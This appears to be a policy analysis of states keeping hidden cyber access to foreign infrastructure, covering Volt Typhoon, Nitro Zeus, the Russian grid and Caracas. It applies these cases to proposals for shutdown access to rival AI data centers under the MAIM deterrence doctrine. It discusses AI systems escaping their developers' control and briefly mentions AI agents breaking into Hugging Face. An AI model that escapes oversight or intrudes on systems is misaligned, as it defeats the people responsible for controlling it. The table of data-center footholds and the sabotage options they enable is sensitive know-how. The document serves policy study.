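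In October, CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024) called the affair a "political farce." The center described an American toolkit named Marble, which disguises the origin of code and can insert text in Chinese, Russian and other languages to mislead investigators. If the description is right, American agencies can fake this kind of evidence, but that doesn't show they did so here. Marble would also have been of little use, since the hackers inside the utilities mostly typed commands by hand and left little code to disguise.

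CVERC countered that the NSA had itself used the term "pre-position" for hidden backdoors in network equipment that the agency had intercepted on its way to foreign buyers. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the charge the next day in *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024). American prepositioning would make it harder for Washington to present the practice as something only its adversaries do, though it would not show that Volt Typhoon was a fiction.

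The reports may have had audiences other than the American investigators. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* interprets the third report as both an attempt to weaken support for Section 702 and part of a campaign to remove foreign technology, including Microsoft's, from Chinese government systems.

Because Beijing denies that the footholds are Chinese, it has never publicly explained what they are for. A state caught with shutdown access would be tempted to deny it too. But if it later said the access was only for emergencies, it would be admitting that it had lied, and the host state would have less reason to believe the explanation.

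### An ambiguous admission in Geneva

In December 2024, about a dozen American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for half a day. According to the Wall Street Journal, the Americans said China did not seem to understand how dangerous prepositioning in civilian infrastructure was, or how far the United States would view it as an act of war. They also wanted to convey doubt that China's leaders, including President Xi Jinping, fully knew what the hackers were doing. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in the Chinese foreign ministry, then made remarks that the Americans understood as linking the intrusions to US military support for Taiwan.

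Wang did not say directly that China was responsible. A former American official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous," but said that most of the delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. The Journal published its account on April 10, 2025. The Chinese foreign ministry denied it the next day, according to Global Times' *'Distortion of facts'* (2025). The spokesperson called the account "complete disinformation" in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025).

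The evidence for the admission is weaker than the wide coverage suggests. SecurityWeek and many other outlets relied on the Journal's report, which was based on unnamed people, including American officials, describing what they thought a Chinese official had meant. The American officials had blamed China for more than a year and may have heard an admission because they expected one. A complaint about arms for Taiwan, even during a conversation about hacking, is not necessarily an explanation of the hacking.

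Dakota Cary, a China specialist at SentinelOne, took the remarks more seriously. He told the Journal that a Chinese official would probably not acknowledge the intrusions, even privately, without instructions from the top of the government. He thought Beijing wanted Americans to know that it had this capability and was willing to use it.

If the American delegation understood Wang correctly, his remarks could work as a threat. A threat needs a harm and a condition. The Americans already knew the harm, because they had found the footholds. Wang supplied the condition, which was American involvement in a conflict over Taiwan. By leaving the connection unstated, he let his government keep denying responsibility in public and avoided committing it to an attack it might later prefer not to carry out.

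Beijing had little to lose by acknowledging the footholds once the Americans had found them. But the Americans could remove the ones they had found, so the threat depended on their believing that others remained. American agencies had said publicly that their victim counts were probably too low.

When a threat is vague, the other side has to guess what it means. American officials could have concluded that an arms sale would be enough to trigger an attack, or that Wang was bluffing.

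An access holder would have trouble reassuring a host state about shutdown access without repeating this pattern. "We will disable your data center only if the AI in it escapes control" also combines a harm with a condition, and the access holder would decide when the condition was met. A hint would be worse than a plain statement, because the host state might assume a more alarming condition, such as its own AI companies pulling ahead. To have any chance of reassuring the host state, the access holder would have to say exactly when it would act, which means admitting to the intrusion.

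### China's accusation about its clocks

On October 19, 2025, China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The center generates China's standard time, which telephone networks, banks, power companies and the military use to synchronize their systems.

*Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) gives the ministry's chronology of the alleged NSA operation. In March 2022, the ministry says, the NSA used a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to take control of several employees' phones. From April 2023 it allegedly used stolen passwords to enter the center's computers and explore the network. Between August 2023 and June 2024, by the ministry's account, it used 42 different tools against internal systems and tried to get into a high-precision timing system. The ministry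 warned that such an attack could cause power cuts, disrupt the financial system and make space launches fail.

Accounts of the alleged purpose differ. City News Service's *China Uncovers US Cyberattack Targeting 'Beijing Time' Center* (2025), relaying a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, says the goal was to preposition the means to "paralyze" the timing system. Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) describes the attempt to infiltrate the system and the possible consequences of damage to it, but does not report a plan to cause that damage.

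The ministry said it had evidence but put none in its post, the Associated Press noted. A Chinese technical agency did publish details, including the names of malware for stealing data, maintaining access and moving through the network, according to Efficient Ops's *NSA‑Backed Attack on China's Time‑keeping Center*. Both spies and saboteurs could use all of these functions. The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the allegations, according to CyberScoop's *China's spy agency accuses NSA of yearslong attack on the country's timekeeping*.

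| | Volt Typhoon, in the American account | The time center, in the Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Way in** | Flaws in routers and firewalls, then employees' own accounts | A flaw in a phone messaging service, then stolen passwords |
| **Disguise** | Hijacked routers, many of them in the United States | Virtual private servers in the United States, Europe and Asia |
| **Feared effects** | Loss of power, water, transport and communications in a conflict | Loss of power, transport and communications, and financial disruption |
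| **Disruption so far** | None reported | None reported |
| **Support for the accusation** | Allied governments and several private companies | Mainly Chinese state bodies |
| **The accused state's reply** | Denial, and accusations against the United States | No direct answer, and accusations against China |

Several competing companies have studied Volt Typhoon independently of the American government, while the time center accusation has no comparable backing. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* reports that Western commentators see a series of such allegations as attempts to deflect criticism. Even if they are right, the accusation could still be true. The center provides timing for the Chinese military, so it is an obvious target for American intelligence whether or not the NSA planned any sabotage.

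Neither government says much about its own access. American officials distinguish espionage from prepositioning in civilian infrastructure, which would excuse some of theirs. According to the Journal, in Geneva they mostly set aside Salt Typhoon's intrusions into American telephone companies because they regarded these as closer to the espionage that the United States also conducts. They considered prepositioning an unacceptable provocation.

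The Chinese statements don't make this distinction. In October 2024, the foreign ministry listed cable surveillance, data theft and prepositioned backdoors together as American wrongs. If the NSA was in the time center only to spy, Washington could regard the operation as normal while Beijing regarded it as an attack, even if they agreed on every technical fact.

China's public responses have stayed within its borders too. The Ministry of State Security helped the time center strengthen its defenses. In an earlier case, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over attacks during the Asian Winter Games (Chen, Master and Lee, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*, April 2025). This resembles the American practice of charging foreign hackers who will probably never appear in court.

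### Whether dormant access breaks international law

Suppose both accusations are true. Whether either state broke international law by being inside the other's networks, without disrupting anything, is unsettled.

The access might count as espionage. No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime, although nearly every state makes it a crime at home. The best-known study of the subject is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a nonbinding work that a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research center in Estonia. They concluded that peacetime cyber espionage isn't unlawful in itself, though the way a state carries it out may be. This conclusion helps an access holder who is collecting intelligence more than one who keeps a foothold without using it to collect anything.

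The intrusion may also violate the host state's sovereignty. The Tallinn Manual's lawyers broadly agreed that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or stops equipment from working. They disagreed about milder operations, but some would have counted planting malware or installing a backdoor as violations.

Governments also disagree about whether unauthorized access is unlawful by itself. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he could not derive from sovereignty any specific ban on cyber operations beyond the existing ban on intervention, meaning coercion in matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. In 2019 the French armed forces ministry said that a foreign state's unauthorized entry into French systems may by itself breach sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024 and called any unauthorized access by one state to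 computer infrastructure on another's territory unlawful. Britain could therefore consider its covert access to a French data center lawful while France considered it a violation. The Chinese ministry's post about the time center also accused the United States of infringing other countries' "cyber sovereignty," as Cui reported, so China seems closer to the French position, at least when it is the victim.

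On the British view, the test is whether the access holder is coercing anyone, and a state that keeps a silent foothold is not. If Wang's remarks were a warning to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan, the footholds would look more like instruments of coercion, though lawyers could still argue about whether such vague remarks are enough to meet the test.

Something similar applies to threats of force, which the United Nations Charter also forbids. The Tallinn Manual says that a state must communicate a threat, openly or by implication, and that the threatened act must itself be an unlawful use of force, so acquiring a capability isn't enough. Under the manual, malware that waits for a remote command normally becomes an imminent attack only after its owner has decided to use it and the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. Most known Volt Typhoon footholds contained even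 less than that, since investigators found no destructive payload. American talk of an act of war is therefore better understood as a political warning than as a settled legal classification.

Whether shutting down a foreign AI system counts as a use of force would depend on how it was done. Halting a computing job causes no physical damage, so many lawyers would hesitate to call it a use of force, although France has not ruled out treating an operation without physical effects as one. Wrecking the cooling system would be a much clearer case. The law also gives a state with shutdown access an awkward incentive to keep it secret. Secret access is hard to classify as a threat of force, but a public statement of when the state would use it might qualify, even if meant to reassure the host country.

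### After the discovery

Neither government has publicly answered the other's alleged footholds with military force, which fits Jon Lindsay's observation that states tend to respond to intrusions with restraint. The two governments also kept talking. CISA launched CI Fortify, which gives advice on operating through a conflict, about a week before President Trump was due in Beijing to meet Xi.

The suspicion has lasted much longer than any single operation. Three years after the first public warning, American officials were still telling utilities to plan for their telephone and internet connections to fail. Chinese denials did not end the suspicion, and neither did the router cleanup, since removing one foothold does not show the host state how many others there are.

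Several features of the case made restraint easier. Nobody had died or lost electricity. The discoveries came over years, and the footholds were spread across hundreds of organizations, so no single one seemed to require an immediate military decision. American officials also knew that their own agencies spied on China. It is hard to tell how much each of these mattered, and some of the American response may be secret.

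One case can't show that a government would be equally patient about an intrusion at an AI data center. The host state might have only a few sites that run its most advanced models, and it would have to worry that the intruder had already copied them. Being sure that the intruder was gone might require stopping the machines, which would give rivals a lead and might be what the intruder wanted. A government that found a foothold during an AI emergency might also have only a few hours to respond. American officials had seven months between publicly naming Volt Typhoon and cleaning the routers, and another year before the meeting in Geneva.

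## American intrusions made for defense or held for a contingency

Outsiders have to infer what the Volt Typhoon intruders wanted, because Beijing denies that the footholds are Chinese. For several American intrusions, evidence comes from the intruder's side, through leaked documents and officials who talked to reporters, which makes it possible to compare what the intruder wanted with what the target could have seen. But the officials had reasons to describe their motives favorably, and the targets have published little about what they found.

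### Breaking into the hackers' own computers

In the mid-2000s the NSA began using the code name BYZANTINE HADES for Chinese intrusions into American networks. Buchanan uses a document leaked by Edward Snowden to describe how the agency dealt with one group of these intruders, BYZANTINE CANDOR. The NSA's defenders wanted to know what the group would do next, so they asked Tailored Access Operations, the agency's unit for breaking into foreign networks, to help. The unit first entered the intermediate machines that the Chinese operators worked through and watched the operators from there. It then got into five of the computers they used to launch their operations.

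The information it collected was useful for defense. It included the source code of new hacking tools, details of the flaws the hackers were exploiting, and biographies of the White House officials and other government and contractor employees they planned to target. The NSA could pass such information to an automated system that protected American networks and was blocking 28 major categories of threat by 2011. Its defenders also had advance warning of a BYZANTINE HADES attempt against four senior military leaders and stopped it, although Buchanan does not say that the warning came from those five computers.

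The access that let the Americans watch these computers would also have let them erase the machines or use them to launch an attack that appeared to come from China. Buchanan gives no sign that they did either. Other Snowden files describe NSA code on servers around the world that could respond to a warning by redirecting traffic or delivering malicious code. The agency's defensive program also used some of an attacker's methods.

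If Chinese investigators had found the intrusion, they would have seen that someone had copied target lists and source code. An adversary planning to cripple China's hackers at the start of a war would have copied the same files. The evidence of a defensive purpose was inside the NSA, in the defenders' request and in how the defenders used the results. China could have checked that evidence only by breaking into the NSA, and it had no reason to take Washington's word. Identifying the intruders as Tailored Access Operations would not have shown their purpose, because that unit also broke into networks to support attack plans.

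Buchanan reports no Chinese reaction to this intrusion, and in Defense One he could only wonder what Chinese officials would have made of it. The leaked document later gave outsiders some of the missing evidence about why the NSA went in, but it can't show what a later president would have done with the access.

This is the closest known example of an intrusion meant to protect, but it resembles only part of what shutdown access would involve. The NSA could act on its discoveries at home, by blocking traffic at the edge of American networks. A state that wanted to stop a foreign AI system would have to act inside the foreign network. Buchanan notes that stationing troops in a rival's territory to watch for an attack would be an invasion whatever the motive, whereas governments have long accepted spying as part of international politics. Shutdown access would begin as spying, but the state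 that held it could also disable something on the host state's territory.

### Nitro Zeus and the work of staying inside

Nitro Zeus was an American plan to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and crucial parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and a war began. The New York Times revealed the plan on February 16, 2016, according to a Reuters report in The Gazette, *U.S. planned major cyber attack on Iran if diplomacy failed* (2016). The makers of the documentary *Zero Days* had found people who took part in it, and the newspaper confirmed the outlines in its own interviews. The White House and the Pentagon declined to comment.

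In *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, Mazetti and Sanger (2016) reported that the planning at its height involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars. It included placing hidden software, called implants, in Iranian networks. The implants could monitor Iran's activities or, if the president ordered it, attack its infrastructure, so Iran could not have told from an implant whether an attack would ever be ordered.

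The plan originated in the Bush administration and was revived in 2009 and 2010. President Obama's aides wanted him to have an option short of full-scale war. They also thought Israel might well bomb Iran's nuclear sites and draw the United States into the fighting. The United States therefore could not count on choosing when a war would start, and it had to stay ready throughout the dispute, which lasted until the 2015 nuclear deal. A state with shutdown access would also have to stay ready, since it couldn't choose the date of an AI emergency.

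They also could not have prepared the attack in the week before a war. It would have required entering and staying in a vast number of Iranian networks, and the planners had only a sketchy idea of how those networks were connected. Since attack code isn't easily retargeted, as Buchanan points out, they would have had to redo much of the preparation for each network. The Modern War Institute at West Point warns military planners against picturing an intrusion as a ladder from reconnaissance to the final effect. Operators gain control of a well-defended network one position at a time, and they often have to return to reconnaissance and look for a new vulnerability before they can advance.

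Intruders have to maintain their access, because routine updates, new machines and changed passwords can shut them out again. This is harder when a plan needs many footholds at once. If it needs 20, and each has a 95% chance of working on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 work is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. Planners who want better odds have to plant spares, which requires more intrusions and more upkeep.

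Shutdown access to a single data center would need fewer footholds. But if the intruder tested one of them, such as an old account, every month, investigators would have more reason to suspect preparation for an attack than if the intruder had forgotten it.

American intelligence agencies had a second, narrower plan that was closer to shutdown access than Nitro Zeus was. They wanted to insert a computer worm into Fordo, an enrichment site deep inside a mountain, and destroy the electronics that powered and controlled its centrifuges. They were worried about what one facility might produce, as a state might be about a particular AI project. The president could have authorized it as a covert operation without a war. Mazzetti and Sanger wrote that it was unclear how the spies planned to get in, and whether they would have needed people inside the country. A closely guarded AI data center could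 present the same difficulty.

The government set both plans aside as diplomacy succeeded. Iran itself dealt with the danger by slowing its enrichment and removing two-thirds of Fordo's centrifuges. But the government could shelve the plans and still keep its access. The report does not say whether anyone removed the implants, and Iran would have had no way to confirm their removal.

The report does not describe any Iranian response to the disclosure either. When Buchanan discussed the plan in 2017, he still had to ask whether Iran would have recognized the preparations as a contingency or feared an attack and escalated. Iran had good reason to fear an attack, since the two governments it would have suspected had already destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at another site, Natanz. That fear would also have been partly right, because the plan was to attack under certain conditions.

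Nitro Zeus was meant to give the president an alternative to bombing, and it might still have saved lives in a crisis. But its planners warned that cutting power and communications could seriously affect civilians, and that a grid is easier to turn off than to restart. Attacking an AI data center's electricity supply would carry some of the same risk if other customers shared the line.

### Code in Russia's power grid

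Nitro Zeus depended on Iran not finding the implants, but the United States reportedly wanted Russia to notice its access. According to a Washington Post report that Defense One described in 2017, the Obama administration adopted an operation after Russia's interference in the 2016 election to implant code in sensitive Russian systems that was "designed to be detected by Moscow." The operation was then in its early stages.

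On June 15, 2019, Sanger and Perlroth (2019) reported in *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia’s Power Grid*, citing current and former officials, that the United States had placed code inside the Russian grid and other targets. Bloomberg's *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says* adds that the Americans had probed the grid since at least 2012, and that there was no evidence they had ever turned off the power. According to Sullivan (2019), in *New York Times: US ramping up cyber attacks on Russia*, nobody had previously tried to place such malware so deep in the grid. The placement was partly a warning to President Putin, and it also positioned the United States to attack if a major conflict began. Sanger and Perlroth reported that supporters of the policy argued it was overdue, because American agencies had warned for years that Russia had inserted similar malware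 into American power plants, pipelines and water supplies.

The two purposes conflict because a warning works only if Russia learns about the code, and Russia can then look for it and remove it. One solution is to reveal that some access exists but not where. The newspaper story did roughly that, perhaps with official approval. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump calls newspaper report on Russia power grid hacking by US ‘treason’* (2019) reports that, according to the newspaper, officials knew about the story before publication and raised no safety concerns.

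President Trump, however, called the story a "virtual act of treason," which is hard to reconcile with a planned message. Two administration officials told the Times they believed nobody had briefed him in any detail about the code. If they were right, Russia had to judge the intentions of a president who may not have known what his agencies had placed in its grid. American officials had the same doubt about Xi Jinping at the Geneva meeting. A state's promise about when it would use its access is less credible if its leader might not know the access exists.

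Moscow's public reply was mild. The Kremlin called the report worrying and said it showed that a cyber war was possible in theory, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Says Report on Alleged U.S. Power Grid Incursion Is Worrying* (2019). A Russian security source told news agencies that Russia saw such attempts and managed to neutralize them, The Moscow Times (2019) reported. The Energy Ministry said the grid was highly protected, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Energy Ministry Says Grid Is Safe, Despite Report on U.S. Cyberattacks* (2019).

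These statements fit the general record of restraint, but they don't show what the Russian government believed. Officials would have wanted to calm the public whether they had found nothing or everything. By claiming that Russia neutralized such attempts, they also told Washington that its warning carried little weight, whether or not that was true.

A state with shutdown access might likewise announce in general terms that it could stop a dangerous AI system abroad. The host state would then probably search its leading AI data centers first, and it might have only a handful of them, whereas Russia had an entire electric grid to search.

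### The blackout in Caracas

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation called Absolute Resolve. Parts of Caracas lost power. President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise that we have," and many early accounts described a cyberattack on the grid.

General Joshua Rudd leads US Cyber Command, the military's organization for network operations. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) confirmed that its personnel had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission, but he did not mention electricity. The same statement accuses China of trying to preposition in American infrastructure. Defense One (2026) went further than Rudd, reporting that cyber effects targeted radar, the internet and the city's power grid, and caused a temporary blackout. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela,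 Nonkinetic Effects 'at the Forefront'* cites a January 27 New York Times report that Cyber Command had been able to attack the grid, though officials would not discuss specific capabilities in public.

However, CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* reports that physical damage alone could explain the outages, according to experts who examined photographs and videos of at least three substations. The images show serious damage, including what appear to be bullet holes and leaking oil. A Venezuelan systems engineer said that power returned within minutes, as it might after a cyberattack, in very few areas, and that the others stayed dark for a couple of hours. Hackers may have briefly interrupted the power before other forces wrecked the equipment. Their participation in the operation is well established, but it is only plausible that they caused some of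 the blackout.

There is stronger evidence that the United States used advance access to Venezuelan networks for spying than for sabotage. Matishak (2026), in *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*, reported that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said cyber operations had built the intelligence picture for the raid. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, judges that the United States "almost certainly maintained access" to Venezuelan networks beforehand, but says that no outsider knows whether it used that access for disruption. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CyberScoop that finding the campaign's cyber targets probably took months, even though the Venezuelan grid was an easy target.

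The Americans could have entered some of the networks specifically for the Caracas raid, since it followed a long military buildup and months of preparation don't show that the access was years old. In that case, Caracas would be an example of a state acquiring access for a planned operation rather than holding it in case of need.

Venezuelan officials blamed missiles for the damage to the substations. In 2019 Maduro had blamed an American cyberattack for a much larger blackout, which most experts attributed to a fire and a decaying grid. RUSI notes that sabotage is hard to distinguish from ordinary failure in such a system. A host state that expected foreign interference might likewise mistake an ordinary breakdown at an AI data center for an attack, especially if it had recently found a foreign foothold there.

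### How often states use access held "just in case"

Measuring how often states use the footholds they keep for a contingency would require knowing how many they have kept and how many of those they later used to disrupt something. Governments keep both numbers secret. Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026), but the figure doesn't separate attacks that used old access from other work, such as looking for intruders in allied countries' networks.

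Cyber Command disabled Iranian air defense systems during the American attack of June 2025, and its role stayed secret for eight months, according to Al Jazeera's *سلاح أمريكا السري الذي عطل دفاعات إيران* ("America's secret weapon that disabled Iran's defenses"). Senators did hear in closed session about the cyber activities in that attack and in the Venezuelan raid, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026).

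Unused access is even harder to count. When an administrator replaces a server and unknowingly removes a foothold, only the intruder may ever know it existed. Nitro Zeus became public because participants talked to filmmakers and reporters, and the number of similar plans that remain undisclosed is unknown.

| Access | Disruption afterwards | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese hackers' computers** | None reported | How long the NSA stayed inside |
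| **Iranian networks, for Nitro Zeus** | The plan itself was never carried out, but later American cyberattacks hit air defenses and communications | Whether the later attacks used any of the same access |
| **Russia's power grid** | None reported by June 2019 | Whether the code is still there |
| **Venezuelan networks** | Cyber effects officially confirmed, without details | Whether they affected the power supply, and how old the access was |

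Even a reliable rate could mislead a host state, because it would combine the chance of a crisis with the chance that a state uses its access in one. Suppose that a crisis has a 2% chance of occurring each year and that the access holder always attacks in a crisis. After ten years, there would still be about an 82% chance that the holder had never used its access. An observer might mistake this lack of use for restraint.

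The American record with Iran suggests that access is much more likely to be used in a crisis. In 2019, the United States reportedly conducted cyber intrusions against Iranian intelligence right after Trump called off a direct strike, according to RUSI. An attack on such short notice suggests that the Americans already had access, although the report doesn't establish this. They also chose it over something more violent, as supporters of contingency access would hope. In the war that began on February 28, 2026, by contrast, cyberattacks prepared the way for bombing. Cyber Command was among the "first movers" and disrupted Iranian communications, according to The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* leaves open whether cyber operations are mainly useful for enabling a first strike. If they are, a government that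 finds a foothold during a crisis has more reason to think an attack is close.

Some access probably remained in reserve even then. Former officials and operators told Breaking Defense (2026) that they expected the cyber mission to shift toward gathering intelligence and some capabilities to be saved for specific moments.

What should count as use is also unclear. Access to Tehran's traffic cameras let Israel track Iranian commanders and study the security around the supreme leader's compound, according to The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader. Such access could contribute to an attack without the intruders disabling anything through the cameras, so a count of disruptive payloads would miss it.

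In 2025 and 2026 the United States used cyber operations alongside military force against Iran and Venezuela, which could do far less damage in return than China or Russia. Fear of retaliation may have kept it from doing the same to China or Russia, or the reason may simply be that it has not fought a war with either. The number of trained people available may also have limited how often it used its access to foreign systems. The Pentagon's cyber policy chief said in September that it now receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can carry out (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). If AI lets the same staff carry out more operations, the United States may use some access that it would once have left unused.

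## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: a proposal to prepare cyberattacks on rival AI data centers

No publicly known American intrusion has targeted an AI system. The best-known argument for preparing such operations is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. The paper predicts that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. It proposes channeling the urge to interfere into a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

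### Two reasons for the same sabotage

Under MAIM, a state threatens to disrupt a rival's AI project before the rival finishes it, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Replying to the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear program.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from an American think tank, restates the argument as three claims:

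1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects that, it will sabotage American projects to prevent it.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The argument also works with the two countries swapped. Each claim assumes the earlier ones are true, so moderate doubts add up. If each claim is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%.

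A state might sabotage a rival's AI project because it fears domination. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state with sole control of superintelligence might even undermine nuclear deterrence, and that its rivals could not trust a promise to use the system peacefully. A state might also fear that the rival's developers could lose control of what they build. Both fears apply to what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. A recursion could give its owner a decisive lead. Because people would supervise it very little, it could also produce a system that nobody controls, which would alarm the owner's allies as well as its enemies.

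A foothold that can halt such a project works equally well whether the system has escaped its developers or is obeying them and giving their country a lead. In the first case, the host state probably wants the system stopped too, as OpenAI did once it understood the break-in at Hugging Face. In the second, the host state wants the system to keep running, so the same command is an attack on one of its most valuable projects.

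Officials who fear both a runaway AI and a dominant rival have no reason to plant a separate foothold for each, so they may not have decided which purpose a foothold serves. Even with a spy in their meetings, the host state might not learn what it was for. MAIM is broader than shutdown access, which would be used only in an emergency, because it would also permit sabotage of a project that is working exactly as its owners intend.

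The paper arranges the possible actions in an escalation ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, since a state has to watch a rival's project to know when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes the steps above it: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. According to MIRI, starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker, which can't be sure the milder methods will work, find out whether it needs the harsher ones.

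The holder of a single foothold could use it for all of the first three steps, first to spy on the project, then to interfere with it quietly, then to shut it down openly. Investigators who find the foothold at the first step can't tell how far its holder means to go, which under MAIM would depend partly on what the host state's own AI companies do next.

### Where access to a data center could sit

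What an intruder can do from a foothold depends on where the foothold is. A state that wanted to stop a large AI system without entering its data center would have four main options.

| Position | What it could shut down | What else it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| **Power and cooling controls** | Every machine in a hall or building, whatever it is running, until staff restore the supply | Damage to equipment, and a wider outage if other customers share the supply. It would not give access to the weights. |
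| **Cluster management, the software that assigns jobs to machines** | Chosen jobs, while the rest of the site keeps working | Theft of weights, quiet corruption of a training run, and use of the chips for the intruder's own work |
| **Cloud administrator accounts** | One customer's machines, perhaps at several sites | Theft or deletion of weights and backups, and an outage for unrelated customers |
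| **Network equipment** | The system's contact with the outside, though it could keep running inside | Monitoring or diversion of traffic, and loss of communications for others on the same lines |

Access to cluster management allows the most precise shutdown, because an intruder who controls only the power and cooling can't stop one job without stopping everything around it.

Access to network equipment helps tell the two justifications apart. Cutting a data center off would contain a system that was trying to copy itself elsewhere, but it would do much less to slow a research project, unless the project was spread over several sites. This access would therefore be of limited use to a state that feared only a rival's success. But it is excellent for spying on traffic and useful for causing an outage in a war, so the host state would still have two hostile explanations to consider.

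Corrupting a rival's training run to make its model slightly worse over several months could help a state that was falling behind, but it would do nothing about a system that was already out of control. If investigators found instructions for corrupting training, they would therefore have strong evidence that the access was not meant for emergencies. They probably wouldn't find any, because the holder of the access could send the instructions later.

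A thorough shutdown would also have to reach the backups, or the system could start again from a copy. An intruder who has found the backups looks like someone planning to destroy the whole project. Using several positions at once, in case one failed, would make the shutdown more reliable, but it would also give the intruder every other power listed in the rows for those positions.

### Announcing a capability that depends on secrecy

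A threat deters only those who know about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that MAIM would work only if the main governments already believed in it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, make a similar point about nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side knowing that the other can retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the need for communication. They want states to signal when they would resort to severe sabotage, and to use milder interference to show they are willing to go further.

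But the owner of a data center can remove a foothold once someone reveals where it is. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examined how states choose between revealing and hiding clandestine military capabilities. Revealing a capability may deter an adversary, while hiding it preserves an advantage for wartime. They argue that the choice depends largely on how well the adversary could respond to the disclosure and on whether the state has other ways to do the same thing.

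By the first test, a state should hide a foothold in an AI data center, because an operator who knew about it could quickly close the account or rebuild the machine. The result of the second test depends on how many footholds the state has. A state with a dozen could reveal one as a demonstration and keep the rest, while a state with only one would lose its access by revealing it. So the state most able to disclose a foothold is the one that has broken into the most places, which is unlikely to reassure the rival.

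Missiles, unlike footholds, still work when an adversary knows about them. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centers give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. A government can therefore make its most violent threats in public, while the milder ones depend on secrecy, which is awkward for a doctrine that calls for states to start with the milder ones. A host state that found a hidden foothold would compare it with an open threat to bomb the same building.

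A state that wanted only shutdown access would have even less reason to announce it. An announcement wouldn't deter an AI system that had already escaped its developers, although it might make the developers more careful beforehand. The state would probably say nothing, and its silence would count against it when the host state found the foothold. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of sabotage deters no matter who is behind it. That may be right about deterrence, but a host state can't ask for an explanation if it doesn't know who the intruder is.

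### Why better security for weights closes off emergency access

Alongside deterrence, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of rogue actors such as terrorists. To do this, companies would have to protect their models' weights from theft by limiting who can administer the machines, monitoring what leaves the network, and investigating unfamiliar logins. These measures would also remove or expose a foreign government's foothold in cluster management or a cloud account. A security system can't let in an intruder who wants to stop the model while blocking one who wants to steal it if both use the same stolen password.

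MAIM relies on security staying fairly weak. Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI companies "remarkably lax." Hendrycks and Khoja see this partly as an opportunity, because it lets states restrain one another. They advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state does so anyway and also refuses transparency and negotiation, they would take this as ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions.

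That inference seems hasty. A company has ordinary reasons to improve its security, such as keeping out criminals, commercial spies and stray AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. Its government may also refuse inspections only to protect trade secrets. MAIM would then produce its own security dilemma, in which even walls, the usual example of a harmless defense, look like preparation for aggression.

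The distinction between theft and sabotage is also less clear under MAIM than it seems. A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, wrote that stealing weights is arguably a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. If governments thought this way, a host state would be right to treat theft and sabotage as parts of one policy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a well-funded AI project might use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software, and might become resistant even to a determined state. If cyberattacks and other covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

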